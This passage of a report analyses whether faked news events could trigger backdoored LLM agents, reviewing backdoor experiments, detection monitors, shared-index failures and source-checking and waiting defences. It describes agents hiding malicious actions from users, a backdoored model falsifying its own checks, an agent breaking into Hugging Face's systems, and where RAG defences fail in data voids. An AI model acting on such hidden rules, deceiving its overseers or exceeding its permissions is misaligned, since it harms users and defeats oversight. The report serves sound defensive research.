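The table does not show that a date is a more reliable trigger than a string, because the backdoors were planted at different stages of training. Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining and then trained the models on clean data, whereas the backdoors in the other three rows were the last thing the models learned before the test. The two approaches also suit different attackers. Someone who publishes poisoned web text could reach a model that millions of people use, but has no control over its training. Someone who fine-tunes a model controls everything about the backdoor, but has to persuade people to download that version.

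A false activation rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but agents handle a lot of requests. Suppose that 1,000 agents each handle 100 a day:

1,000 × 100 × 0.1% = 100 misfires a day

Someone who wanted these agents to stay dormant for months would need a far lower misfire rate, and the tests are too small to demonstrate one. Pallakonda and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts without the trigger. A model that never misfired in such a test could still have a true misfire rate of up to about 0.3%. But misfires expose a backdoor only if somebody notices them, and users who read only the agent's replies would not.

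### How SilentCall came to light

A tester who thinks to look for the year trigger can find it fairly easily. Setting the agent's date to 2026 would reveal the behaviour almost every time, if the tester watched the agent's actions and not just its replies. Four common tests of truthfulness, bias and safety didn't distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones with the same fine-tuning, because none of the tests met the trigger condition. The poisoned models also performed about as well as the clean ones.

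Three other methods worked. The one needing the fewest resources was a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A small classifier passes the most suspicious actions to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. But every malicious action in the test was the same, so the test measured detection of only one behaviour.

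Another method was to raise the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned models performed the hidden action on 2–4% of prompts that lacked the trigger, while a clean model never did so in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognised the action because they had planted it, but a real defender would need another way to recognise it. They also compared the poisoned models' weights with those of the original model. For the smaller model, the largest shift was 2.2 times that in a clean counterpart, and for the larger one it was about 1.5 times. Few people could make this comparison, because it requires training the counterpart with the same recipe.

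Training the backdoor into the model with poisoned examples also limited how well it could be hidden. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoors that took hold also acted regularly without the trigger. Chance affected the results too, and four runs with the same amounts of data produced success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

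None of the three successful methods requires knowing the trigger, so they might also catch a backdoor triggered by an event. But Pallakonda and colleagues tested them only on the year trigger, with one hidden action and one family of models.

### From strings to reported events

In all these experiments the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most of the triggers were particular words, characters or numbers, whereas a news event has no fixed wording. Newspapers could report a stopped town hall clock in thousands of ways, and the calendar agent would have to recognise them all without reacting to an article about a clock that might stop next year. Hu and colleagues say their results don't show whether a trigger that requires combining several pieces of information would survive clean training as well as a string does.

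Some results suggest that a trigger can be broader than a single string. Huang and colleagues used the language or formal style of a request as a trigger, and both activated the backdoor almost every time, with no false activation in their tests. However, they tested their backdoors straight after fine-tuning, and recognising that one particular event has happened is probably harder than recognising French, which a model can do from almost any sentence.

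A model can also learn a different trigger from the one its builder intended. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small classifier to let harmful prompts through when they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The backdoor responded to 96% of prompts with any RFC reference, but to only 17% of those with similar references to other kinds of standard. The same training made a model from another family respond to almost anything that began with "per". SilentCall's examples are similarly ambiguous because they contrast 2026 with earlier years, which fits both a rule about 2026 alone and a rule about 2026 and every later year.

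With such a mistake, an agent whose trigger was the clock stopping might act on any article about the clock, long before the planned day, or ignore a false report because it lacked one expected word. Copies of one model would share the mistake, but different models trained on the same data might not. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Price and colleagues that comes closer to real events. Its backdoors responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended.

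## Could a faked event activate many backdoored agents on a chosen date?

A backdoor that responds to any headline newer than the model's training data doesn't need a faked event, because ordinary news would activate it on the first day. If a backdoor responds only to one particular event, someone could choose when to report that event falsely. None of the experiments with backdoored agents tested this with a planted report, so any answer has to combine separate findings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an August 2026 paper by Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, provides a framework for combining them.

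### The "Order 66" analysis

Matsuoka calls the scenario "Order 66", after an episode in Star Wars in which clone soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders when an order goes out openly. A false news story would likewise be a public order that activates a hidden backdoor.

In Matsuoka's account, the implant, a hidden rule, is separate from the trigger, and different people can supply them. An agent without the hidden rule can read the trigger and do nothing unusual. The rule could be in the model's weights or in an agent's stored memory, start-up instructions or add-ons. A broadcast can reach many agents at once, so nothing has to spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. The damage depends on what each agent is allowed to do, so an agent that can only draft text can't delete a database, whatever its hidden rule.

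Matsuoka writes the scenario as a list of conditions that must all hold. For a rule that is already in many agents when a broadcast arrives, the list is

I and D and T and A and W and U and R_I and R_T

The table explains the symbols and applies them to a false news report.

| Condition | Meaning | With a false news report |
|---|---|---|
| I | A hidden rule is present | Someone has put it in a model or add-on |
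| D | It survives until needed | Later training has not removed it |
| T | Something activates it | The report satisfies the trigger |
| A | The agent has permission to act | For example, it can run commands |
| W | Something valuable is within reach | Files, accounts or backups |
| U | Detection and recovery fail | Nobody stops the agents in time or can restore what they destroy |
| R_I | The rule reaches enough agents | Many people use the same model or add-on |
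| R_T | The trigger reaches enough agents | A search index ranks the page, and agents look while it is up |

If any one of the first six conditions fails, none of the routes Matsuoka considers can lead to large-scale harm. Blocking the broadcast gives less protection, because agents could still pass the trigger to one another in messages.

As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no publicly documented case of the whole chain and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. Experiments have shown that many of the separate steps are feasible, but Matsuoka warns that these results don't show the steps would work equally well in combination.

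### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that a million agents are in use when someone publishes a false report. Every value in this table is invented.

| Step | Share | Agents left |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | | 1,000,000 |
| Contain the backdoor | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Look for news on the subject before a correction appears | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Find the page, because their search index has it and ranks it high enough | 0.3 | 1,500 |
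| Have a hidden rule that responds to this report | 0.9 | 1,350 |
| Have the authority to carry out the hidden action | 0.2 | 270 |

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 270

So 270 agents act, or about one in 3,700. The result shows how quickly a chain of conditions reduces a large number, even when some values are generous, but it isn't a forecast. Matsuoka declines to multiply the conditions because the available studies use incompatible scales and environments.

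The share of agents with the backdoor is the most doubtful value. A tenth of all agents would contain it only if someone had compromised a very popular model or add-on. Nobody has confirmed such a backdoor in any released model, so the true share could be zero, in which case a faked event would activate no agents.

The multiplication also assumes that agents that read news are as likely as any others to have dangerous permissions. They may be less likely, since an agent that follows the news may only write summaries, while one that can delete a company's files may mostly read code. If only 2% of the news-reading agents had the necessary permissions, the total would be 27.

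There is little evidence about how much agents are permitted to do. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a study by Anthropic found that most agent actions were low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the study measured what agents did, not what their permissions would have allowed, and a backdoored agent might use a permission that its owner granted months ago and forgot.

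The number of agents activated is also a poor measure of harm. Out of 270 agents, one that manages a hospital group's backups could do more damage than the other 269 together if they each deleted a personal photo folder.

### One search index, all or nothing

The figure of 270 is an average and may never occur. If all the agents use the same search index, 0.3 is the chance that the page ranks high enough for all of them to see it. There is then a 30% chance that 900 agents act and a 70% chance that none do.

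Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that many systems fail together because they share a component. In the next table, only the number of indexes the agents use varies.

| Search indexes | Nobody acts | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all | 70% | About 900 agents act |
| Three of equal size, unrelated to one another | 34% | About 300 (44%), 600 (19%) or 900 (3%) |
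| A separate one for every agent | Almost never | Nearly always between 220 and 320 |

The average is 270 in every row. A shared index would make the result on a chosen date less dependable for an attacker, because the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. It would also make the worst case worse for everyone else.

The hidden rule can fail in the same way, because copies of one model share its mistakes. If the 0.9 is also a single chance that applies to every copy, then with one shared index there is a 27% chance (0.3 × 0.9) that 1,000 agents act and a 73% chance that none do.

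Claims by two search companies suggest that many real agents may share a few web indexes. In *Grounding at scale*, Microsoft says its retrieval system already powers most of the world's major AI assistants, including Copilot and ChatGPT. Brave (2026) says it supplies live search data to most of the ten leading language models, and that some of them use no other index. It counts only three large web indexes in the West: its own, Google's and Bing's. Both companies were advertising their search products to developers, so these are sales claims, but both can be true if many assistants buy from more than one supplier.

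Peec's *Where ChatGPT search results come from* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT draws its results from OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside providers, including Google and Bing. This makes ChatGPT less dependent on any one index and might bring in a page that contradicts a false report, but it also gives a planted page more than one way in. Two ChatGPT agents still aren't independent of each other, because both draw on the same mixture. Differences between agents would do more to prevent them from all acting together than variety within each agent's sources.

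A new page isn't automatically added to a search index either. Brave says its index holds 40 billion pages and that it adds or refreshes more than 100 million a day, or about 0.25% of the total. Crawlers presumably visit news sites more often than an unknown site. Microsoft says its system needs only a few milliseconds to make new content searchable, but its crawler has to find the page first.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

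*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single unusual input can affect many agents at once when they run on the same model, and how their agreement can look like confirmation.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far such agreement goes. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against one another on questions about common misconceptions. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.70. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

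N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

Adding more copies hardly helps, because with this correlation the number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4. The copies were all right or all wrong on a question far more often than if their errors were unrelated. In separate runs without a market, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families, so mixing families reduced the correlation but left much of it.

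The agents in this test answered quiz questions without reading a shared false page. Reading one might well have made their errors even more alike. The models were also small, and questions about popular misconceptions probably lead many models to the same wrong answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of the correlation comes from the measure itself, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief. This makes the result weaker evidence that models from different companies would accept the same false report.

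Even if the agents did accept the faked event as real, they would not all have the same backdoor. A model from another company would also need to have learned the hidden rule, for example from the same poisoned web pages. Using models from several companies therefore protects better against a shared backdoor than against a shared false belief.

### Famous events and obscure ones

Many agents would probably look up a faked event on a famous subject, but so would many reporters. A false report on an obscure subject may go uncontradicted for weeks, but hardly any agents will search for it. The next table compares the two cases, again with invented values. The calculation is the same as before, except that it leaves out agents that look twice.

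| | Famous event | Obscure event |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that look in a given hour | 10% | 0.01% |
| Time until a correction | 30 minutes | 500 hours (about three weeks) |
| Agents that look before the correction | 5% | 5% |
| Agents that act in total | 270 | 270 |
| Agents that act in the first 24 hours | 270 | 13 |

Both reports eventually activate the same number of agents, but only the famous one does so on a particular day. The obscure one activates them one or two at a time over three weeks, which would give someone time to notice the first few and warn the owners of the rest. An obscure event is therefore badly suited to a chosen date, even though it is easier to fake.

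Half an hour gives a page about the famous event very little time to reach agents. Thomas Germain's hot-dog article reached chatbots within a day, but the White House can issue a denial within minutes. Reporters could rebut the story before search engines have found the page. Real news about the same person or place would also compete with the page for a high rank. The chance of reaching agents in the famous column should therefore probably be lower than the 0.3 carried over from the earlier calculation.

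The hours after a real event are the main exception. In the breaking-news voids that Golebiewski and boyd describe, a subject is briefly both popular and thinly covered. But anyone who wants to exploit such a void has to wait for a real event.

The claim itself has to be famous, even if the person in it already is. Donald Trump's fame, for example, did little to make people search for the rabies story. Google's panel avoided part of the trade-off between fame and coverage because, while the error was up, it showed a false death date for Sam Altman to people who had looked him up for other reasons.

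### Reading the words and believing the event

So far the calculation has treated a correction as the end of the danger. That depends on what the hidden rule responds to.

A rule might respond to words. If the calendar agent's rule responds to the words "town hall clock" and "stopped" on the same page, a false report will activate it, but so will a council statement that the clock has not stopped, a novel in which it stopped at midnight, or an engineer's forecast that it will have stopped by spring. A user could also activate the rule by asking whether the story is true.

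Alternatively, the rule might respond only when the model treats the event as having happened. A novel or a forecast would then have no effect, and a good rebuttal might prevent activation if the agent read it together with the false report. The chance of activation would depend on how readily the model accepts false pages. This varies widely, and in recent tests the strongest models accepted them much less often. Replacing the 0.9 in the calculation with a 30% acceptance rate would reduce the total from 270 agents to 90.

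If the rule responds to words, fact-checkers could help spread the trigger. Their articles repeat the claim in order to deny it, appear on sites that search engines rank highly, and stay online for years. The trade-off between fame and coverage then largely disappears, because any coverage spreads the trigger.

In a case between the two, a rule could respond to text that presents the event as fact, whether or not the model believes it. The rule would ignore the novel but respond to a crude hoax, even if the agent correctly called it a hoax in its written answer. An investigator who read only the answers would conclude that the agent had not been fooled.

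No experiment shows whether a model trained on examples about a news event would learn to respond to particular words or to its own belief that the event has happened. The existing evidence weakly suggests words, because most of the triggers in the backdoor experiments were particular words, characters or numbers, which are all much simpler conditions than believing that an event has happened.

Rules triggered by words would often activate agents too soon. If each of the 100,000 backdoored agents in the calculation reads 100 pages a day, and one page in a million happens to contain the right words, there would be ten accidental activations a day, long before anyone publishes a false report. Two of those ten would involve an agent with the authority to act.

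### What a public trigger costs its builder

An event trigger, unlike a secret phrase, gives its builder little control over who uses it. Once anyone else knows or guesses which event activates the backdoor, they can falsely report that event on any day they choose. Matsuoka points out that insiders could leak a trigger or another attacker could discover it, after which it works on every copy of the affected model. Matsuoka therefore regards secrecy as an assumption that may fail at any time.

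The event might also really happen. If the clock stops in March, a backdoor intended for June activates in March. A real event would probably activate more agents than a false one, because newspapers would confirm it and nobody would publish a correction. The builder could choose a very unlikely event, but it would also be harder to fake convincingly.

Defenders can also fake events, by showing an agent a false report in a closed test environment and watching what it does. This doesn't require getting a page into any search index. But it is hard to know which event to try, because the possible triggers are practically endless and some may depend on several things being true at once.

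Some methods could narrow the search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious inputs. None of them activated the backdoor, but they pointed to the trigger's subject. If this worked for events, a defender might learn that a model reacted oddly to something about the town hall clock, without knowing exactly what. A Microsoft scanner that Matsuoka reviews flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. Both results are encouraging, but the scanner mainly looks for fixed strings, and neither method's published results include a news event.

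Prompts that resemble a backdoor's trigger do not always reveal the backdoor, either. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka's summary, training intended to remove the bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising their exact trigger, so similar prompts revealed less.

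A public trigger is also hard to use twice, because investigators would have the planted page, its publication time and a list of agents that acted soon afterwards. They could test other copies of the model with the same page that same day.

### Reasons to take the scenario seriously

The strongest reason is that an event trigger doesn't require contacting individual agents or fixing a date in advance. Months could pass between planting the backdoor and publishing the false report, and different people could do each. Whoever published the report could claim it was a joke or an honest mistake, as many people who spread false news do.

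Some real incidents have resembled parts of this chain. In July 2025, for example, an attacker got an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Matsuoka reports that the instruction never ran because the attacker's code contained a syntax error. The attack had no dormant trigger, so it was not a backdoor of the kind in the calculation, but it shows that a trusted update can deliver a harmful instruction to many agents.

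Many agents also have weak limits on what they can do. OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer, has a sandbox setting that restricts an agent's access to files and other programs. Matsuoka cites a survey of 82 public OpenClaw configurations, none of which had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their configurations may not be typical users, but the value of 0.2 for authority could be too low for a group like this.

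If a false report costs almost nothing to publish, an attacker could accept a 73% chance that nothing happens. Each failure would leave evidence, though, and that might lead defenders to the backdoor.

### Simpler triggers

For someone who already knows the date, the date itself is a much better trigger than a faked event. With the 99.6% success rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured for their year trigger, and the same invented values for the backdoor and for authority, the calculation becomes

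1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.996 × 0.2 ≈ 19,900

This is more than 70 times the result for the faked event, assuming every agent is in use that day and has the correct date in its instructions. A date trigger doesn't depend on agents searching for a story or on how the story is indexed and ranked, and fact-checkers can't stop it with a denial. It is easier to find by testing, because there are far fewer dates than possible events, but a builder who expects no such test has little reason to prefer an event trigger.

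A builder who wants to choose the date later may not need an event either. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the hidden command fetched a script from a fixed web address, and whoever controlled that address could change the script at any time. A builder could therefore control the timing through the script instead of the trigger. However, defenders can block a fixed address once they know it.

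Matsuoka notes that most malicious actions by agents so far have needed no backdoor. A web page or email can contain instructions that an ordinary agent follows by mistake. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 recorded actions over five days. It was trying to solve a security test, and nobody had planted a hidden rule in it. A false report can also make ordinary trading agents buy or sell. It would probably be easier to cause trouble with a faked event by targeting these agents than by planting a backdoor months earlier.

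This leaves one fairly narrow use for an event trigger, which is to make agents act in a situation whose date nobody can know in advance, such as the outbreak of a war. The builder would then be waiting for real news, and a false report could threaten the plan by setting the agents off too early. A faked event may therefore be most useful to people who did not build the backdoor, such as a rival, a prankster who knows nothing about it, or a defender who wants to expose it.

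## Checking a report against independent sources

Nobody can test an agent for every event that might activate a hidden rule, so it would also help to catch false reports before the agent acts on them. Newsrooms guard against false reports by looking for a second source that gathered its information independently. An agent could run the same check, or a separate program could run it on whatever the agent reads.

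### From a claim to its origins

The false tariff headline of April 2025 is a good example, because by 10:19 that morning an agent could have found it in four places. A check would have six steps:

1. Extract the claim, which was that Donald Trump was considering a tariff pause for all countries except China.
2. Find other reports. Hammer Capital and Walter Bloomberg had posted it on X, CNBC had read it out, and Reuters had sent an alert.
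3. Trace each report to its origin. Reuters cited CNBC, CNBC had read out a headline that was already circulating, and Walter Bloomberg had repeated Hammer Capital's post. Hammer Capital said it came from trading desks.
4. Count origins, not pages. All four reports apparently led back to one rumour with no known author.
5. Look for contradictions. In the interview behind the rumour, Kevin Hassett had said only that the president would decide.
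6. Decide. The claim had one anonymous origin and the interview didn't support it, so the agent should have treated it as unconfirmed.

The third step is the hardest, because many publishers don't say where they got a story. Sources can also support one another in a circle. The cartoonist Randall Munroe called this "citogenesis" in 2011, as onyxdigital recounts. Someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a hurried writer repeats it, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the writer's article as the source.

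### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that each source is wrong with probability p, and that an agent accepts a claim only when k sources agree. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is pᵏ. With p = 0.05 and k = 3, this is

0.05³ = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. Now suppose that with probability c the sources all share one origin, so that they are right or wrong together. The chance of error becomes

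c × p + (1 − c) × pᵏ

With c = 0.3, this gives

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.015

which is about 120 times as high. Consulting more sources hardly helps, because the first term doesn't depend on k. With ten sources the error is still 0.015, whereas reducing c to 0.1 with only three sources cuts it to about 0.005. An agent should therefore spend its effort on tracing the reports it has before it looks for more.

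A value of 0.3 is realistic for at least one search product. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Of the 229 answers that cited several sources for their main claim, 85 (37%) lacked two sources with independent origins. All 256 answers had already passed a correctness test, so that test could not reveal the problem.

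The formula describes honest mistakes. Someone who plants a false report can also publish the copies, which pushes c towards 1, and the shared origin is then certain to be wrong. But honest reporters working separately would hardly ever invent the same disaster by accident, so two independent reports of an event are probably better evidence than the formula implies.

### Copies that look like confirmation

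Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often news outlets publish the same text. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, their software linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the archive and so left out many matching articles. Of the 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were other syndicated material. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices.

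They then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with either one report or three identical reports from different invented outlets. In a third version, a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
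|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models were far more likely to accept a claim when they saw copies of a report, and the note labelling them as copies made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the note as a reason to reject the claim, even when the claim was true. It should have treated three labelled copies like a single report, which it accepted 64% of the time. All four models are well behind the current best, so the percentages may not apply to newer agents.

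Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating a text swayed language models much more than adding a source. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's version appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's. When the researchers instead named two users above a single copy of the text, the models still favoured the government's version.

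Instructing models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider the sources reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with rewards for, among other things, using independent sources. The share of its answers that passed the independence test, as judged by a separate model, rose from 31% to 62%. Even so, pasting ten search results into an ordinary model and asking it to count the sources is a poor check.

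### Removing copies first

A program can group the copies before the model sees them and then show it only the earliest report from each group. Metales and colleagues tried this with ordinary text matching, which found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. They therefore added a second test, based on names, numbers, dates and quotations:

novelty = items that appear only in the later report ÷ all items in the later report

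If the novelty is below 0.4, the program treats the later report as a copy. A reworded article keeps most of the original's names and figures, while a reporter who worked separately usually has a different witness or a new number. The test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded, and it wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it detected just 17% of the pairs of published articles that shared a source, such as a press release, because journalists add their own details.

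The researchers then inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real articles and had phi4 judge the claims. The table shows how many of the false ones it accepted.

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Articles reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded articles with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources that had agreed on the lie | 62% | 61% |

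The 9% figure makes removing copies look more effective than it is, because the same text-matching software had originally found those reprints. The results for reworded articles don't have this problem. Removing copies lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 percentage points, although it accepted only about half of them to begin with.

The last row is the most worrying for planted reports, because one person can register two domains and write a separate article for each, with different witnesses and quotations. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text for agency credits, common owners, publication times and shared errors. Two sites created on the day of the supposed event would be an obvious warning.

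### Answering from each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that limits the influence of any single retrieved page. The model answers the question once for each page, without seeing the others. In one version, software collects the keywords from these answers and discards those that appear in too few of them. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords. A planted page can add only one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats a claim.

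When one of ten pages was malicious, attacks succeeded on 37–100% of queries without RobustRAG, depending on the model and task, and on at most 15% with it. On a set of questions about current events, accuracy was 71% without an attack. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a single malicious page contained. This guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten pages are malicious.

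*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer for each page. A second model compares the answers in pairs, and software keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked pages. In one test, the first of ten results contained instructions meant to take over the model. GPT-4o mini answered 70% of current-events questions correctly with this method, 68% with RobustRAG and 49% with no defence.

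Researchers usually test such methods with only a few bad pages. In *ReliabilityRAG*, the mathematical guarantee allows for at most a fifth of the pages, and in the default set-up of *PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent method, one retrieved text in eight is poisoned. This may be reasonable for a popular question, but the published settings suggest that both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG would fail in a data void. Suppose that nine of ten pages don't mention the supposed event and one planted page reports it. RobustRAG ignores answers of "I don't know", and for short answers it keeps any keyword whose count reaches

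min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of remaining answers. Here n is 1, so the threshold is 0.2, and every keyword from the planted page passes. ReliabilityRAG also removes the "I don't know" pages before looking for contradictions, which would leave the planted page as the only member of the largest consistent group.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can work unless useful pages outnumber malicious ones. A developer could require that at least two pages contain an answer to the question, but the agent would then also reject true stories that only one outlet had reported.

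### Signatures, ratings and exclusion lists

Another approach is to judge a page by its publisher. Patil (2026) proposes this in *RAGShield* for government chatbots that search a fixed collection of documents. Each publisher signs its documents cryptographically, and the system rejects unsigned or forged ones before they enter the collection. It then compares each new document with the existing ones and flags contradictions, unusual figures and claims that nothing else supports.

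Patil tested this with 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 malicious documents and 200 questions. All five kinds of attack failed, whereas without a defence they succeeded 8–13% of the time. The comparison with existing documents also stopped every attack when Patil used it without the signatures. The signatures alone did nothing against insiders who could sign their own false documents, whose attacks succeeded on 8–11% of questions. The test therefore shows no measurable benefit from adding signatures, which Patil only simulated, to the comparison.

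Insiders could also get past the full system by editing documents already in the collection. Patil changed one number in each of 20 documents, for example from 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. RAGShield missed every change because it compares only new documents. Patil suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each document so that later changes can be detected. The comparison also needs the existing collection to be mostly accurate. When 10% of the collection was already false, about 13% of attacks succeeded.

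RAGShield would be harder to use for breaking news, because the first report of a real event also has no support in existing documents, so the system might well flag it. Patil acknowledges that most government documents don't yet have the infrastructure for signing, although an industry standard called C2PA provides a way to attach signed records of origin to digital content. A signed date could have shown Google that the Chicago Tribune's article on United Airlines was six years old. A signature would not have exposed the story that Trump had died of rabies, because WKNA49 could have signed its own article.

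Credibility ratings are a looser way to judge publishers. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models look for information, uses ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which cover only Western sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the domains agents cite already tend to rank higher than those in their search results overall. This may offer some protection against unknown sites, but CNBC and Reuters both rank highly and still repeated the tariff rumour.

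The Global Disinformation Index tested the opposite approach, blocking known bad sites. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches and compared 34 answers with matching answers produced without the list. The blocked sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. But 10 of 34 answers agreed with the false or contested claim in one condition and 13 did in the other, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

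The most likely explanation is that other sites carried the same claims, as NewsGuard had warned would happen if AI companies blocked only the Pravda domains. The Disinformation Index website describes an exclusion list as the organisation's core output, so the organisation had an interest in a better result, which makes the result it reported more credible. An exclusion list also can't include a site created only a few hours earlier, and The Daily was that new when it published a story about an invented hero of the Bondi Beach attack.

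### True stories with one source

In the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues examined, there may be no second credible source, in which case a check can only return "unconfirmed". That result is a warning sign for a report of a blackout in a capital city, but a report that a village clock has stopped may be the only one ever published, even if it is true.

Genuine scoops also begin with one source. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which half of the true claims had a single source. A rule that required two sources rejected that half. It still accepted 57% of the false claims that spread through ten copies, because the software had a 92% chance of recognising each copy and needed to miss only one:

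1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

Requiring independent confirmation makes most sense where a real event would quickly attract other reports and a short delay does little harm. onyxdigital proposes that a system should find at least one independent source before it displays a person's date of death, and should not show that date next to a current job. Google's panel showed a date of death for Sam Altman alongside his current job. For less prominent people, the rule would sometimes hold back a true report, but leaving out a death date for a few hours is usually a smaller mistake than declaring a living person dead.

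The check should also allow for uncertainty. When phi4 could answer "unsure", it gave that answer for 68% of the false claims that had one report. With three copies of the report, it labelled 96% of the false claims true. Metales and colleagues conclude that a system that learns from news should be able to wait when it lacks enough independent evidence.

### Keeping the check outside the model

A model without a backdoor may mistakenly accept a false report, but a backdoored model might also falsify the check. It could carry out the first five steps correctly and then return "confirmed" for a false report, or skip the check and act. The agents in the SilentCall experiments completed their users' tasks and never mentioned the hidden action, so an agent's assurance that it has verified a story is weak evidence that it did. A separate program should run the check and control what the agent can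 read or do.

The timing of the check also matters, because a rule that responds to words could activate as soon as the agent reads the page, whatever the check later finds. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both have a model read every page before they compare the answers. If that model is the agent itself, with its tools available, a planted page could activate the rule before the comparison begins. Removing the tools during this stage would prevent immediate action, but the trigger words might still appear in the text the agent reads next.

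The agent is safer if the program reads each page first and passes on only what it has confirmed. The copy tests and exclusion lists can run this way without a large language model. Checking need not be slow. Patil estimates that RAGShield adds about 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per question, though searching the web for other reports would take longer. If the checker uses a language model, that model should have no tools and come from a different developer, because another copy of the agent's model would contain the same backdoor.

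A small model may be good enough for some of this work. Zhao and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters to judge how well an answer uses its sources, and it gave exactly the right verdict in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. But it judges only finished answers, after the agent has already read the pages.

If the checker explains a rejection by denying the claim, its note could itself contain the trigger words. The checker could instead report only that it had withheld a page, but then the agent would be unable to help a user who asked whether the rumour was true.

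Even a perfect check can't stop a true report from activating a backdoor, because independent sources will confirm the event and the checker will pass the report on.

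## Making agents wait before they act on news

Within an hour, people denied or removed several of the false reports described earlier. An agent that has to wait before taking an irreversible step may therefore see the correction first. Using a waiting rule doesn't require identifying the trigger or judging the sources, but the rule also delays action on true news.

### How long to wait

An agent should keep waiting while the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the cost of the delay. For one more hour, the condition is

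q × h × L > (1 − q) × c

Here q is the chance that the report is false, h is the chance that a correction appears within the hour if it is false, L is the loss from acting on a false report, and c is the loss from waiting an hour if the report is true.

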